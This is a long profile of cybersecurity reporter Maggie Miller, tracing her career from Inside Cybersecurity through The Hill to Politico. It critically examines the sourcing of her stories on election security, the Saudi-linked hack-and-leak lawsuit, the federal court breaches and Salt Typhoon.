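# Maggie Miller: Cybersecurity Reporter at The Hill and Politico

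## What was Maggie Miller's career before Politico?

Maggie Miller is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity policy in Washington. (The mathematician Maggie Miller is a different person.) She covered it for the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity from 2017 and for The Hill, a newspaper and website about Congress and national politics, from 2019, before joining Politico in January 2022. She discussed the first two jobs in *Understanding Cyber Threats in Elections and Infrastructure with Maggie Miller* (October 2024), a podcast interview from Forcepoint, a company that sells security software.

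A reporter on this beat mostly covers how governments respond to malicious code and how they use it, and spends little time on how the code works. Stories look at which federal agency responds when hackers get into a company or a hospital, how much Congress is willing to require of industry, and what Russia, China or Iran wanted from a particular break-in. Miller gave Forcepoint's hosts an example of why this is a political matter. The government would know more or less what kind of act it faced if someone bombed New York City's power grid, she said, but nobody has really settled what the response should be if someone shut the grid down with a cyberattack, which would cost far less to carry out.

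A few institutions come up constantly in her work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, such as power, water and telecommunications). The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and Cyber Command runs military operations on computer networks, and one person leads both. The office of the White House's national cyber director has led the writing of national strategy.

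Much of this federal system did not exist when Miller started. The Department of Homeland Security designated elections as critical infrastructure in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. A 2018 law created CISA by giving an older office in the department a new name and status. Congress later created the post of national cyber director, after the first Trump administration had abolished a similar White House job and members of both parties objected.

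### Education and internships

Miller is from Austin, Texas, and attended American University in Washington. According to her guest biography from Forcepoint, she earned a BA in broadcast journalism, with a minor in international studies from the university's School of International Service. A trade-press notice, *The Hill hires Miller to cover cybersecurity* (Roush, 2019), describes her fields more loosely as "journalism" and "international relations" and dates her graduation to 2017. As a student, she was a section editor and then vice president of the campus chapter of Her Campus, an online magazine for college-aged women.

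In 2015 she spent a semester in London, studying at Boston University's campus and interning at GRNlive, a network of foreign correspondents. Back in Washington, she interned at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, and helped cover the 2016 presidential election. At the British Embassy, she worked with the digital and communications team, tracking news coverage of Britain. Her biography also lists KXAN, the NBC affiliate in Austin, Moment Magazine in Washington, and the environmental group Conservation International, without dates or job titles.

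None of this had much to do with computers, and Miller told Forcepoint that she had no background in technology or cybersecurity when she took her first job on the beat. The foreign affairs half of her education was probably the more useful one, because much of cyber reporting concerns what other governments are doing, and a reporter can quickly learn technical basics such as what a phishing email is.

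### Inside Cybersecurity, 2017 to 2019

Miller says she "fell into" cybersecurity. She was not long out of university, wanted policy work in Washington, and was applying for a wide range of jobs when Inside Cybersecurity hired her. She started at the beginning of 2017. The publication belongs to Inside Washington Publishers, which also has titles on federal policy in other fields, including defense and health care.

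Few people outside Washington have heard of the trade publication. Miller told Forcepoint that she thinks lawyers made up a lot of its readership, and that it covered regulation in great detail. In Gregory Agency's *What Maggie Miller of The Hill looks for in a cybersecurity story* (2020), an interview for people who pitch stories to reporters, she said its readers often worked in cyber policy themselves and wanted far more detail than a general newspaper would print. Much of her own writing for the publication followed how various sectors got their cyber rules.

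Roush lists her main subjects as election security, autonomous vehicles, rules for the "internet of things", and the ongoing debates about cybersecurity in Congress. Election security was the liveliest of these, and Miller joined the beat just as the argument over the federal role in it was starting. Russian hackers had targeted voter registration databases in several states in 2016, and the federal government responded by designating election systems as critical infrastructure. The designation brought election offices more attention and resources but was controversial at the time. States run American elections, and many Republicans in Congress dislike anything that looks like a federal mandate on how to run them.

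Autonomous vehicles and connected devices were slower and more technical subjects. A hacker might be able to interfere with a car driven by software, so somebody has to decide what protection the manufacturer owes the passenger and which regulator checks. Connected devices, known in the trade as the internet of things, are ordinary objects with a network connection, such as cameras, thermostats and factory sensors. Many are cheap, and their makers have little reason to spend money on securing them, because the harm from a hijacked camera often falls on someone other than its buyer. A trade reporter can follow questions like whether government should set a minimum standard, and for which devices, through every draft.

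Miller worked at Inside Cybersecurity for about two years and four months. She started in early 2017, and Roush reported her departure in May 2019, though Miller said on the podcast that she was there for almost three years.

Miller attributes her career's rise to timing. "I fell into cybersecurity at the exact right moment," she told Forcepoint's hosts, citing the aftermath of the 2016 election, the creation of CISA, and then a series of large attacks. Her explanation is plausible. Cybersecurity mostly interested lawyers in 2017 but was front-page news within four years. Miller had spent the quiet period reading draft regulations, so she knew the agencies and committees before most of her competitors needed to.

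### The Hill, 2019 to 2021

The Hill hired Miller in May 2019 to cover the same subject for a very different audience. She told Gregory Agency in November 2020 that its readers had every level of interest and expertise, so a story needed a much larger impact to be worth writing. Her usual pieces on the regulatory process often did not work there. On the podcast, she said she calls it "The Hill newspaper" so that nobody thinks she worked for a member of Congress, a job she says she would never take.

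She said she tested a story by asking whether she could relate it to the federal government and what it would mean for the American public. A major data breach at a well-known company would pass, as would the outcome of a congressional hearing. The test suits a general newspaper, but it can exclude important subjects. A security standard for connected devices may eventually protect more people than any story about a single breach, but it is very hard to make national news of it during the years when officials are still writing it and outsiders can still change it, which is when the trade press covers it.

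Miller was often on a tight deadline, so she valued sources who answered quickly and gave her something short but detailed. She especially liked those who could explain a complicated matter in words most readers would understand. She recommended *Dawn of the Code War*, a book by John Carlin and Garrett Graff on the international cyber threat, to people in public relations who wanted to learn about cybersecurity.

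She spent much of her first two years at the paper covering the 2020 presidential election. Three weeks after the vote, Gregory Agency asked her which election security story had been underappreciated, and she said people had lost sight of how secure the election had been. She said officials at every level of government had rethought their defenses after 2016 and worked much more closely with one another and with the social media companies. The count took longer than usual, but there were very few cybersecurity problems on Election Day, which she thought "speaks volumes" about the work of the previous four years.

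Her conclusion was reasonable, but a quiet day is weaker evidence than it seems, because skilled intruders avoid detection. The next month, December 2020, investigators found an example outside elections, the SolarWinds hack. Hackers linked to Russia had entered US agencies and companies by hiding code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software helps organizations manage their networks. Customers installed the update themselves, following good security practice. The hackers had already been inside for months when Miller gave her interview, and nobody covering cybersecurity knew.

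Miller remembers SolarWinds, with some affection, as the story that ruined her Christmas, because she worked on it through the whole holiday. She told Forcepoint that days like that are exhausting but rewarding in their way.

Her list of subjects in November 2020 also included cyberattacks on hospitals during the pandemic, the incoming Biden administration's plans and the effect of changes in federal leadership on national security. She expected Washington's focus on technological threats from China to outlast the Trump administration. She thought the dispute over Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, would also continue. She expected ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, to get more attention. It did in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the line that carries much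 of the East Coast's fuel. On the podcast, Miller named that attack and SolarWinds as the events that made the American public notice cybersecurity.

### The Al Jazeera lawsuit

When asked in 2024 for her favorite of her own stories, Miller mentioned several, but only one from her time at The Hill. She said she was "pretty proud of" a piece about a journalist for Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, who was suing in the United States over an online harassment campaign linked to the Saudi crown prince. Her description fits *Al Jazeera journalist files hack and leak suit*, which The Hill published in December 2020.

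The journalist is Ghada Oueiss, a Lebanese anchor at the channel. She alleged that she was the target of a hack-and-leak operation, in which someone steals private material and publishes it to damage its owner. According to her complaint, she drew the Saudi government's attention by persistently reporting on the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, the *Washington Post* columnist killed in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. Hackers then broke into her phone, stole pictures of her in a swimsuit, altered them to make her appear naked, and spread them on Twitter, where some got more than 40,000 retweets within hours. Insulting hashtags about her trended in Saudi Arabia.

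She sued Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, and Mohammed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), along with officials of both countries and several American citizens. She filed the case in federal court in Florida, where some of those Americans lived. Her lawyer, Dan Rashbaum, told The Hill that some of the most gruesome activity had happened there, and that he hoped at the least to make the public aware of what these governments and their American helpers were doing.

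The article draws on four sources from the plaintiff's side: the court filing, an interview with Rashbaum, a statement from Oueiss and an opinion piece she had published in the *Post* that summer. The Hill asked the Saudi and Emirati embassies for comment and printed no reply from either. Such one-sided sourcing is normal for a story published on the day of a filing, when the defendants may not have seen the complaint, and the article mostly handles it properly by attributing each claim to its source. The exception is a sentence that describes the people Oueiss sued as the same group of officials accused of killing Khashoggi. The article does not identify who made that accusation, and the defendants included Florida residents whom nobody in the story connects with the murder.

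Miller's story on Oueiss's lawsuit was not a scoop. Courthouse News reported on the 93-page complaint, and both CyberScoop's *Al Jazeera journalist files lawsuit accusing Saudi, UAE crown princes of hack-and-leak* and the Miami Herald covered the suit. The reports differ on the number of defendants. CyberScoop counted 19, the Miami Herald reported the two princes and more than 20 others, and The Hill reported almost two dozen. When the court issued summonses, The New Arab's *US court issues summons for MbS, MbZ over hacking* quoted the complaint from Miller's story in The Hill.

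Miller said on the podcast that she liked the story because it let her dig into what it means to work as a journalist under that kind of harassment. Oueiss described the harassment soon afterwards in *Al-Jazeera’s Ghada Oueiss on hacking, harassment, and Jamal Khashoggi*, published by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group. She said that the online attacks had risen sharply after the leak and that, since Khashoggi's murder, she feared they might foreshadow a physical one.

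One defendant, the UAE cybersecurity company DarkMatter, which Oueiss accused of hacking her phone, asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. In October 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed that request in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiff* (2021). EFF argued that private companies should not have foreign sovereign immunity, which limits when people can sue foreign governments in American courts. The suit was still pending that December, when Miller left The Hill.

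When she retold the story in 2024, she said that the crown prince was paying some of the people harassing Oueiss, a claim that was not in the article. Evidence of payment had emerged since the article, but it implicated a different Saudi prince, Sattam bin Khalid al Saud. Pfenniger (2023), in *From Trump supporters to a human rights attorney*, reported that a Florida woman who had attacked Oueiss online told German lawyers that an intermediary had paid her on Sattam's behalf. PayPal receipts showed at least four transfers of $2,500 from the intermediary between November 2019 and March 2020. The woman also said that, over dinner in Dubai, DarkMatter employees had discussed discrediting Oueiss, and that the company was to hack Oueiss's phone at the prince's request.

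Everyone she named disputes this. The prince said he had not paid her, the intermediary said he did not recall the transfers, and DarkMatter's chief executive at the time said the company had no part in the hack. The woman had also changed parts of her story before. Receipts now support the claim that money reached at least one of the Americans, which no one could have printed in 2020, but they do not show that the crown prince paid anyone. Pfenniger and her colleagues took more than six months to establish this, as part of a project with over 100 journalists from 30 outlets.

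Miller's last day at The Hill was December 29, 2021, according to Talking Biz News, and she was due to start at Politico in mid-January.

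## What has she reported for Politico since 2022?

Miller joined Politico in January 2022, the month hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites. Russia invaded Ukraine in February. She told Forcepoint that she wrote almost only about these events for her first two months.

She started on the technology and cybersecurity team. In September 2022 Politico moved its three cybersecurity reporters, Miller, Eric Geller and John Sakellariadis, to the national security team. Roush (2022) published the staff memo on September 20 in *Vogt, tech and cybersecurity editor at Politico, becomes national security editor*. Their editor, Heidi Vogt, a former correspondent in Africa and Afghanistan, moved with them. The two teams had already been producing stories together. The merger suited the beat because defense and intelligence reporters already call most of the officials who deal with foreign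 hacks.

Many of Miller's stories appear on Politico Pro, a subscription service for people who work in policy. These readers want much the same coverage as her readers at Inside Cybersecurity did, so she can again write stories that would have been too narrow for The Hill. In May 2025, for example, she reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which secures the Pentagon's networks, would lose 10 percent of its workforce to cuts and resignations. Miller (2025) summarized that story on Bluesky, as she does with many others.

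### Ukraine and other conflicts

Her early stories covered the hacking that accompanied Russia's invasion of Ukraine and U.S. efforts to help Ukraine. On the morning Russia attacked, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used, and Western governments later blamed Russia. Miller kept covering the war and interviewed several Ukrainian officials, including some in telecommunications who told her they were facing huge cyberattacks while half of their workforce was at the front.

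Miller gave that figure from memory on a podcast, without naming the company or agency, so it is best taken as approximate. But it suggests that many of the engineers needed to keep a phone network running under attack may be in the army, a problem that is easy to miss from Washington.

She has also covered the cyber side of the war in Gaza, and in June 2025 she discussed hacking in the conflict between Israel and Iran on two podcasts. She worries more about Taiwan. She told Forcepoint that a Chinese invasion would almost certainly begin with mass cyberattacks, and that the United States would feel them too. American officials have accused China of hacking into US infrastructure ahead of a possible war. Miller gave the example of the railroads and airlines that would carry American troops, whose networks might all fail just when the military needed them.

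She compared this to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. It was an accident, but people at first thought it could be an attack, and Miller remembers waking up to about 60 messages. The outage shows how much damage a single failure can do. The war in Ukraine supports her prediction less clearly. Russia began its invasion with cyberattacks, but Ukraine kept most of its networks running, and missiles and artillery did far more harm.

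### Bots at Ticketmaster

The story that got Miller the most feedback from friends and family was about Taylor Swift tickets. In November 2022, Ticketmaster's website couldn't handle the demand for Swift's tour. Miller and her colleague Josh Sisco broke the news that hacking problems had contributed, including a huge number of bots, which are programs that try to get tickets faster than people can.

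This was a policy story as well as a celebrity one, because senators were asking whether a lack of competition had made Ticketmaster careless. Its parent company, Live Nation, told them in January 2023 that bot traffic had been three times as heavy as any it had seen before, and that bots had also attacked the servers handling buyers' access codes. The attack may well have been that bad, but the company had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and a severe attack wouldn't rule out carelessness by a dominant seller.

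### The UN cybercrime treaty

Miller does not usually cover the United Nations, but she told Forcepoint that she loved writing about its cybercrime treaty. Russia proposed the treaty in 2019, and the United States and its allies suspected from the start that Moscow wanted international justification for surveilling its own citizens. But cybercrime is a problem nearly everywhere, and governments broadly agreed that the UN should address it, so the Americans and Europeans joined Russia and China in the negotiations. A UN committee approved a text in August 2024.

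Much of the objection to that text concerns its rules on sharing evidence. The treaty commits countries to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments punish criticism of officials that heavily. A country can refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, but this protects a dissident only if the government receiving the request chooses to refuse.

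When Miller described the dispute in October 2024, the White House had not decided how to vote in the full General Assembly. Digital rights groups were pressing it to vote no or abstain. The counterargument was that the United States might then have no say over later additions to the treaty, which Russia and China could use to make it worse. People she had talked to thought the text might be more of a victory for those two countries than for governments that really wanted to tackle cybercrime.

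The European Union had announced that same week that it would vote in favor, and Miller took this as a hint of what the White House might decide. She believed the EU had its own vote, though she told listeners to check. The EU is an observer that can speak in the General Assembly but not vote, and each of its 27 member states votes for itself. If anything, her mistake understated the importance of the announcement, since a common European position usually brings 27 votes.

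The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus on December 24, 2024, with the Biden administration's support. Governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, where the EU signed but the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Miller had said she was not sure how much the presidential election would affect the outcome. The election did not change the adoption, but it left the decision about signing to the Trump administration.

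### The breaches of the federal courts

Politico's coverage of hacks against the federal courts shows how reporting on this beat builds up over time and how much it relies on anonymous sources. Miller wrote a follow-up with Sakellariadis on August 7, 2025, and a story about a senator's letter later that month. Colleagues may have written the July 2022 story on an earlier breach and the August 6, 2025, story that broke the news of the new hack.

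The target was the federal judiciary's electronic filing system. Lawyers and judges use one part of it, CM/ECF, to upload and manage documents, and the public can read many of them through another part, PACER. Some filings are under seal, including indictments of people who do not yet know they face charges, search warrants that police have not yet carried out, and records that identify informants.

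The courts first acknowledged a problem in January 2021, when their Administrative Office announced an "apparent compromise" of the system. Little more came out until a House Judiciary Committee hearing on July 28, 2022. The committee's chairman, Jerrold Nadler, said three hostile foreign actors had breached the system, according to Bloomberg's *US Investigating ‘Significant’ Breach of American Court System* (2022). Nadler said his committee had learned only that March how extensive the breach was.

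Politico's story on the hearing, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Justice Department Investigating Data Breach of Federal Court System*, was unusually well sourced. Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, testified in public that his staff were working with judges around the country on the breach. A committee aide, speaking anonymously about a private briefing, called the possible impact on the department "staggering". That remark was weaker evidence because the aide, unlike Olsen, would not have to answer for it. When Nadler asked Olsen whether the breach had affected his division's cases, Olsen could not think of anything in particular. Both may have been honest, since the aide was talking about what might have happened across the whole department.

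Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the Administrative Office on the day of the hearing. He asked when the hackers got in, how long they went unnoticed and what they saw. According to Wyden (2025), the office refused to answer.

Three years later, Politico reported another hack of the federal court filing system. Its first story, excerpted at length in beSpacific's *Federal court filing system hit in sweeping hack*, relied on two people who were not authorized to speak publicly. They said hackers had probably exposed sensitive data from courts in several states, and they feared this might include the identities of confidential informants. One said the Administrative Office had realized around July 4 how serious the matter was. When the story appeared, no official had confirmed any of it on the record. The office declined to comment, the FBI referred Politico to the Justice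 Department, and the department did not immediately reply.

The next day, the judiciary issued a statement confirming "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" on its case management system and promising tighter security. Smalley noted in *Federal judiciary tightens digital security as it deals with ‘escalated cyberattacks’* that officials would not discuss the scope of the hack or who was behind it, and that the statement did not address whether the hackers had exposed informants. Politico was therefore right about a serious attack, but the most alarming detail in its report remained unconfirmed.

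Miller and Sakellariadis published their follow-up that day. Their sources told them that congressional committees were briefed in July on the breach, and one person who attended a briefing tied the new incident to a breach dating back to 2020. Other reporters quickly supported both points. Bloomberg's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025) cited its own unnamed source linking the breach to weaknesses from 2020, and a spokesperson for the Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that several committees had been briefed.

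The new hack's connection to earlier breaches is less clear. Bloomberg described the 2020 intrusion as part of the SolarWinds hack, but Nadler told his committee in 2022 that the breach he was describing was separate from SolarWinds, which had also affected the courts. There may have been two intrusions in 2020, or one described in two ways, and the judiciary has not explained the discrepancy. "Dating back to 2020" could also mean that the same hackers never left, or that new ones got in through an old vulnerability.

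Politico went further on August 12 in *Hack of federal court filing system exploited security flaws known since 2020*. A senior law enforcement official and a person with direct knowledge of the hack said that it was not particularly sophisticated and had used weaknesses the courts already knew about. This contradicts the judiciary's own description. The anonymous account is more believable on this point, because an institution that has just lost sealed files has an incentive to exaggerate the hackers' skill. The account also fits with what Judge Michael Scudder, who chairs the judiciary's technology committee, told Congress in June about the system being outdated and needing replacement. A capable intelligence service could still have used such a simple method. The New York Times' *Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (2025) reported the same day that investigators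 had found evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible.

On August 25, Miller was the first to report that Wyden had written to Chief Justice John Roberts. He wanted the National Academy of Sciences to conduct an independent public review of both hacks and of how the courts manage their technology. Her summary matches the letter, which is public.

The letter adds little evidence about the hack itself, though, because Wyden cited Politico for both the news of the breach and its link to old security holes. A reader who saw Politico's stories and then the letter might mistake them for two independent sources. The same applies to *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* (Leiserson, 2025), a policy analysis that relies on press reports for the connection between the incidents.

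Wyden is more useful on how the courts run their systems. Each of the 94 district courts and 12 appeals courts can choose its own security practices because no binding minimum applies to all of them. Since 2015, federal law has required executive agencies to use multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. The courts planned to require it for the filing system only by the end of 2025, and in a form that Wyden considers too weak. Government technology experts had advised the judiciary to have five to seven people rebuild the software piece by piece. Instead, Wyden wrote, the judiciary published 188 requirements for a contractor building a new search feature.

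Wyden blamed all this on incompetence and a cover-up. Leiserson was less harsh on the court officials. Rooting out the hackers in 2020 would probably have meant shutting down a system that every federal court needs each day, to protect what seemed to be a limited amount of data. Officials chose to keep it running, watch it more closely and replace it gradually. That choice was defensible in 2020, but keeping quiet about the breach is much harder to defend. Leiserson pointed out that the courts have no power to classify information, so at least some of what they found on their own networks must have been unclassified, and they could have told the public about the breach.

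Officials confirmed somewhat more in the following weeks. Matt Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, told reporters that the judiciary was taking "special measures" in cases where the hack might have exposed information, according to ABA Journal's *After PACER hack, judiciary takes 'special measures' and 'technical steps'*. Senators received a classified briefing on September 9, according to Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*. Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* reported that Wyden later accused Roberts of stonewalling and announced legislation. Meanwhile, courts had gone back to paper for some sensitive filings, and nobody seemed to know how the public would be able to read them.

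### SharePoint and the limits of checking

Readers had much less information by which to judge another of Miller's stories from August 2025. She reported for Politico Pro that hackers had breached the networks of at least seven federal agencies through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft had disclosed the flaw in July and blamed Chinese hackers. In her public summary, Miller attributed the number of agencies to "two individuals familiar with the matter".

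That phrase could refer to an official who had seen the list of affected agencies or to someone who had heard about it in a meeting, and the difference greatly affects how reliable the figure of seven is. Two sources are better than one only if they got the figure from different places. Readers do not know whether they did, though Miller presumably does, and those without a subscription could see little beyond the headline and her summary.

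There are good reasons to use unnamed sources. People who discuss an active breach without permission can lose their jobs, and agencies rarely volunteer that they have been hacked. Miller's Bluesky profile invites people to contact her through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and she asked Forcepoint's listeners who work in security to send her what they see. A reporter who accepted only named sources would mostly repeat press releases, and could not have published the courts story until the judiciary made its statement. The best a reader can do is check how precisely a story describes its sources and wait to see whether a rival outlet, a document or an official backs it up.

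### Appointments at the NSA and the Pentagon

Miller wrote several stories about leadership changes during President Trump's second term. On August 21, 2025, she and Sakellariadis reported that Joe Francescon, a defense and White House official in the first Trump administration, was the pick for deputy director of the NSA. Six days later, she broke the news to Pro subscribers that Laurie Buckhout, the acting head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, would step down the following week for another post in the administration, temporarily leaving the office without a leader.

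The biggest vacancy was the joint leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command, which had no permanent holder after General Timothy Haugh was fired in April 2025. In early September, Miller shared a Politico exclusive that Trump was expected to nominate Lieutenant General William Hartman, the acting chief of both organizations. The post did not credit the story to her. The job went to General Joshua Rudd instead, though the exclusive may have been accurate when Politico published it, since it described only what Trump was expected to do.

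The Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026. Miller, still a cybersecurity reporter for Politico, discussed the confirmation on LiveNOW from FOX, a streaming news channel, and said it finally filled a critical military position.

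## What is Morning Cybersecurity, and what part has she had in it?

Miller also writes for Morning Cybersecurity, Politico's newsletter on cyber policy, mostly as a contributor. From November 2024, she and John Sakellariadis took turns hosting it while Politico looked for a new writer. Whoever hosted an issue put it together and signed it.

Politico Pro subscribers get an issue every weekday. Monday's is free to anyone and goes out by 10 a.m. under the name Weekly Cybersecurity, although the host still welcomes readers to Morning Cybersecurity. The free issue includes a notice advertising Pro to readers who want the newsletter every day. Politico also sells sponsorships. CyberArk, whose software controls who can log in to a company's systems, sponsored the December 2 issue, *The holiday cyber sprint* (Sakellariadis, 2024).

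That issue shows what readers are paying for. Sakellariadis led with the decisions due in Washington before the end of the year: a defense bill with three weeks left to pass, an executive order rumored to run to 60 pages, and Trump's choices to lead CISA and the national cyber director's office. Lobbyists and agency lawyers need such a list, but it would interest few other people. Several shorter items follow the lead, then a joke from social media and "Quick Bytes", a handful of one-sentence links to stories by Politico and its competitors. The tone is chatty throughout. In *Cyber's next chapter this election* (Gedeon, 2024), for example, former host Joseph Gedeon asked readers to settle whether "Halloweekend" falls before or after a Thursday Halloween.

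Most issues carry a line below the host's name crediting colleagues, such as "With help from Maggie Miller". The amount of work behind that credit can vary widely. Miller's interview with George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, supplied a whole item in *Gallagher's farewell tour* (Gedeon, 2024), the February 12, 2024 issue, which Gedeon hosted. Barnes told her that China's hackers were "patient learners" who would give up a quick win if they could watch and learn instead. He also expected any Chinese meddling in that year's election to be careful enough to avoid detection.

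On December 2, Sakellariadis introduced an item with "As Maggie writes in", the newsletter's usual way of crediting a colleague's contribution. The item covered a report by Fortress Information Security, which had examined more than 2,000 software products used by utilities. Fortress found around 9,000 vulnerabilities, more than 800 of them highly exploitable, and traced about 80 percent of the total to 20 components. Its chief executive, Alex Santos, told Miller that those components were everywhere and posed a "systemic risk". He may be right, but his company sells utilities help with this kind of problem, and the item quotes nobody else.

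Hosts often write as "MC", as in "MC can confirm", without saying which reporter confirmed the news. Only passages that name Miller, or that she wrote as host, are clearly hers.

### The succession of writers

When Miller arrived at Politico in January 2022, Sam Sabin was writing Morning Cybersecurity. Sabin left that July after 15 months, according to *Politico cybersecurity reporter Sabin is departing* (Roush, 2022). She went to Axios to write Codebook, a rival cybersecurity newsletter. In August, Politico hired Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity. Sakellariadis had just spent a year in Athens studying the European Union's cyber policy, according to *Politico hires Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity* (Roush, 2022).

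By February 2024 Gedeon was the host, and by late November he had left. Miller opened the November 25 issue by announcing that she and Sakellariadis would take turns hosting "for the next few weeks". She warned that they might not match Gedeon's banter and wished their editor luck finding a replacement. Sakellariadis hosted the following Monday.

The job went to Dana Nickel, who had been a digital producer at Politico since 2023. Roush (2025), in *Politico taps Nickel to cover cybersecurity*, reported on March 13 that Nickel was anchoring the newsletter, so the search probably took longer than a few weeks. Miller stayed on the cybersecurity beat but no longer needed to host the newsletter. Her work has very likely kept appearing in it, since hosts routinely summarize their colleagues' stories.

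### The issue of November 25, 2024

Miller led her first issue of the rotation with Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into American phone and internet companies and spied on the phones of politicians, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who had just won the election. China denies involvement.

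For part of the lead, Miller spoke to Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, the day after his committee's classified briefing on the hack. He told her that the briefing had "rocked them" and that this was "the most serious breach in our history". He also thought Americans needed to know how many of the major phone companies the hackers had compromised. Warner was a strong source because he was a named official who had just seen secret evidence, but he gave her a judgment and no details. His comments were also no longer exclusive when the issue came out, since he had made similar remarks to the *Washington Post* a few days earlier, as Miller acknowledged.

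The most alarming claims came from a public panel at the Halifax International Security Forum, an annual meeting of Western officials in Canada. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that the Chinese government could listen to the cell phone calls of anyone not using a specialized app, and that the hackers had access to "every single one of our major telecommunications companies". Miller also quoted Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was at the forum, on the need for NATO countries to spend more on cyber defense, but did not say whether Klobuchar was speaking on a panel or to a reporter. The lead's most useful number, up to 80 affected telecom companies in the United States and abroad, came from a story Sakellariadis had published for Pro subscribers that Friday.

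Miller's next item covered CYBERWARCON, a security conference held near Washington on the same Friday as Rounds's panel. She is unlikely to have attended both in person, and may have followed one online. Morgan Adamski, the executive director of Cyber Command, told the conference that the command had sent teams to more than 30 countries in the past year to look for weaknesses in allied networks. She said hackers were "second-guessing their operations" as a result. Mike Torrey, a security engineer at Meta, said his company had blocked most of what Doppelganger, a pro-Russian disinformation network, tried to post.

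Both speakers were assessing their own employers' work. Miller headed the item "Mission (somewhat) accomplished", an odd headline to put below a lead on perhaps the worst breach in American history, though she included Torrey's warning that the network's operators came back every day. Adamski's remarks could support a gloomier headline, such as the one Fortune's newsletter used that morning, *Chinese hackers are mobilizing, U.S. official says* (Nusca, 2024).

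Colleagues supplied most of the rest. An item on Russian threats to NATO countries began with a story by Politico's Victor Jack about a speech that Pat McFadden, a British cabinet minister, was to give that day. Miller added comments from Halifax, including a Google executive's claim that cyberattacks on NATO countries had quadrupled in a few years. She called McFadden the "Cabinet Secretary", which is the title of Britain's most senior civil servant. Jordyn Dahl, the only colleague in the "with help from" line, wrote about new Coast Guard rules for Chinese-made cranes, which make up around 80 percent of those at American ports. The closing links went to a story by Sakellariadis on candidates for Trump's cyber posts and one by Suzanne Smalley of The Record on facial recognition at airports.

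Only the interview with Warner is clearly Miller's own reporting. That is a reasonable amount for a newsletter published five days a week, and much of a host's work is choosing what to lead with and organizing other people's findings.

Four weeks earlier, on October 28, Gedeon hosted and Miller only helped. He put Salt Typhoon well down the issue, after items on congressional races and on a State Department office that fights foreign disinformation. Miller's visible contribution was again a lawmaker's reaction. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told her he had always assumed he was an interesting target for China and other countries, and was careful with his devices. The more substantial news in the item was that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, would look into this one. Gedeon attributed this to two unnamed people,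 credited the *Wall Street Journal* with reporting it first, and wrote that "MC can confirm" it, so nobody outside Politico can tell whether Miller worked on that part.

### What later emerged about the hack

The figures for Salt Typhoon have changed several times, partly because they count different things. In October 2024 Gedeon wrote of at least 10 telecom providers and roughly 40 people whose communications the hackers had targeted. On the day of Miller's issue, Risky Biz News' *Four PR firms are behind a Chinese propaganda network* reported that the FBI had notified fewer than 150 victims. In late December the White House put the number of American telecom companies at nine, which is consistent with the 80 in Miller's issue because that figure included foreign companies.

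The FBI gave much larger numbers in August 2025, counting at least 200 American organizations and 80 countries, according to a *Washington Post* story in the Daily Herald. Defense One reported in *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) that officials had told some 600 organizations the hackers were interested in them, though the hackers did not necessarily break into them all. The hackers had obtained more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, according to Nusca's *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (2025). They had also reached a system that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, and this access could show China which of its spies the United States was watching.

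CISA announced a joint advisory with the FBI, the NSA and foreign agencies that month, and listed transportation, lodging and military networks among the targets alongside telecoms. A spy agency could use hotel records, which can show where an official sleeps, along with phone records of whom that official talks to. In the FBI's copy of the advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the agencies wrote that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, but unlike most headlines, they declined to adopt the name. Some of what the advisory covers may therefore be the work of other Chinese groups.

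Rounds's claims in Miller's lead now look partly right. The hackers did get into the biggest phone companies, but T-Mobile, which Miller listed among the victims, largely avoided a widespread breach by catching them early. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Sakellariadis had linked to the company's own, milder account a week after Miller's issue. When Rounds spoke of listening to anyone's calls, he was describing what the hackers could do. They are known to have targeted the calls and texts of hundreds of people at most, although they collected records on far more.

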